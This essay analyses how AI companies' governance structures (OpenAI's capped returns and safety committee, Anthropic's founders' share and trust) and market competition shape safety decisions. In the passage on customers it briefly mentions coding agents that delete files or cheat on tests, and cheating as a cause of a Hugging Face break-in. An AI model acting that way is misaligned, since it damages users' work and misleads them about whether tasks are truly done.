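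OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any returns above the cap would go to the non-profit. Investors would therefore gain no more from an enormous success than from one that just reached the cap, which weakened one motive for racing.

Russell notes in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025. The change removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI needed money to compete, and a funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk from $40bn to $20bn if OpenAI had not restructured. OpenAI's non-profit still appoints the company's board.

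California's attorney general cleared the change after OpenAI signed a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, and the committee can block a release. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

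Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its structure gives outside shareholders even less influence. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. A holding company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

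The founders together own roughly 10% of the company, according to the filing, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. After giving that away, they could still control most votes with about 2% of the shares. They would have less to gain from a higher share price, though their remaining stake would still be worth a fortune.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose share carries no right to profits, elects most of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Many employees own shares, so some of the people who could help overrule the trust have a financial interest in doing so.

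| Structure | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's former cap on returns | Investors profiting from gains above the cap | Pressure to reach the cap |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The release of a model it thinks unsafe | Harm that occurs while the company is testing a model |
| Anthropic's founders' share | Shareholders replacing managers who slow down | The founders deciding to speed up |
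| Anthropic's trust | Shareholders choosing most of the board | The founders and employees overruling it |

None of these arrangements removes the need to pay bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417bn in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131bn in hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could probably afford a short pause. A long pause would be much harder to afford, even if the founders voted for it.

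Investors can also respond without voting. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some may pay less for shares in a company that has to balance their interests against the public's. If they do, raising money would cost Anthropic more than it would cost a rival with no such duty.

Staff can also limit what a governance structure achieves. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The board could not run the company without them, and Altman was back within five days.

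### Asking to slow down together

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that companies may be unable to reconcile the race for AI with safety. The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7tn on expanding AI over the next five years. To earn that back, they have to outpace their competitors and keep customers from switching to models that anyone can download and run, which can be cheaper.

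Anthropic takes a similar position in its filing. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did. It also says it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up the development of better AI. Race models predict this reasoning, but a company could also use it as an excuse, since it gives up nothing by offering to stop if everyone else does, as long as nobody else agrees.

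Companies have asked for common safety rules, and their critics say they have also sought an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output. An agreement to delay new models would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would also protect the companies from competition. Sharing reports of dangerous incidents is much less of a problem because it doesn't require anyone to sell less or charge more. In Tsoy's model, deployers would earn more if they all agreed to spend less on safety, so they could even use a broad exemption to weaken safeguards.

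The objection that rules serve established companies is strongest where compliance has a fixed cost. If testing a model to the required standard cost $50m, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of a year's revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $100m would spend half. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by exempting small developers or paying for their tests. An exemption would be harder to justify if a small developer's model were as dangerous as a large developer's.

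Some people do not think safety requires a slowdown. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at Palantir, told Mills people can work out how to make these models larger safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, does not believe anyone can, and thinks the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models.

### Where competition has favoured safety

Business customers often want the same things as safety researchers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. An airline that has to pay for such mistakes has a reason to choose a more reliable model. A software company doesn't want a coding agent that deletes its files or cheats on tests to make faulty code look finished. Cheating was also one of the main causes of the Hugging Face break-in, so training that makes agents more useful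 to customers may sometimes make them safer for everyone.

Some safety practices have also spread between rivals. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards mainly protect people who are not customers, so companies do sometimes spend money on outsiders' safety when no law requires it.

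Market pressure was only one reason companies published safety frameworks. Governments had also asked for them, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. A company may also copy a rival's policy because publishing one takes little effort.

Companies can weaken safety practices they adopted voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not first ensure adequate protections, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. Competition can thus spread a practice while it demands little of companies, then put pressure on them to weaken it once keeping it would mean falling behind.

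### Why four cases cannot establish a rule

These cases are well documented because something went wrong or because a company had to explain itself to investors. A company that quietly cancels a dangerous feature usually leaves no public record. We therefore can't use the cases to estimate how often competition leads companies to take too little care.

We also can't separate the effects of competition from those of other causes. OpenAI might have missed the warning signs in May because it was in a hurry, or because large organisations often fail to pass information to the right people. Government laboratories, which don't sell products, also have serious accidents. California and the European Union had some AI-specific rules by 2026, so the later cases did not take place in an unregulated market.

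Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of the GPT-4o update but did not say whether managers were worried about a rival's product. Outsiders would need internal messages to find that out, and lawsuits may eventually make some of them public.

Researchers could learn more from the companies' launch records. They could check whether companies released, delayed or changed each update that users liked but expert testers had doubts about. If companies overruled their testers more often just after a rival launched a new model, that would be much better evidence that competition was the cause.
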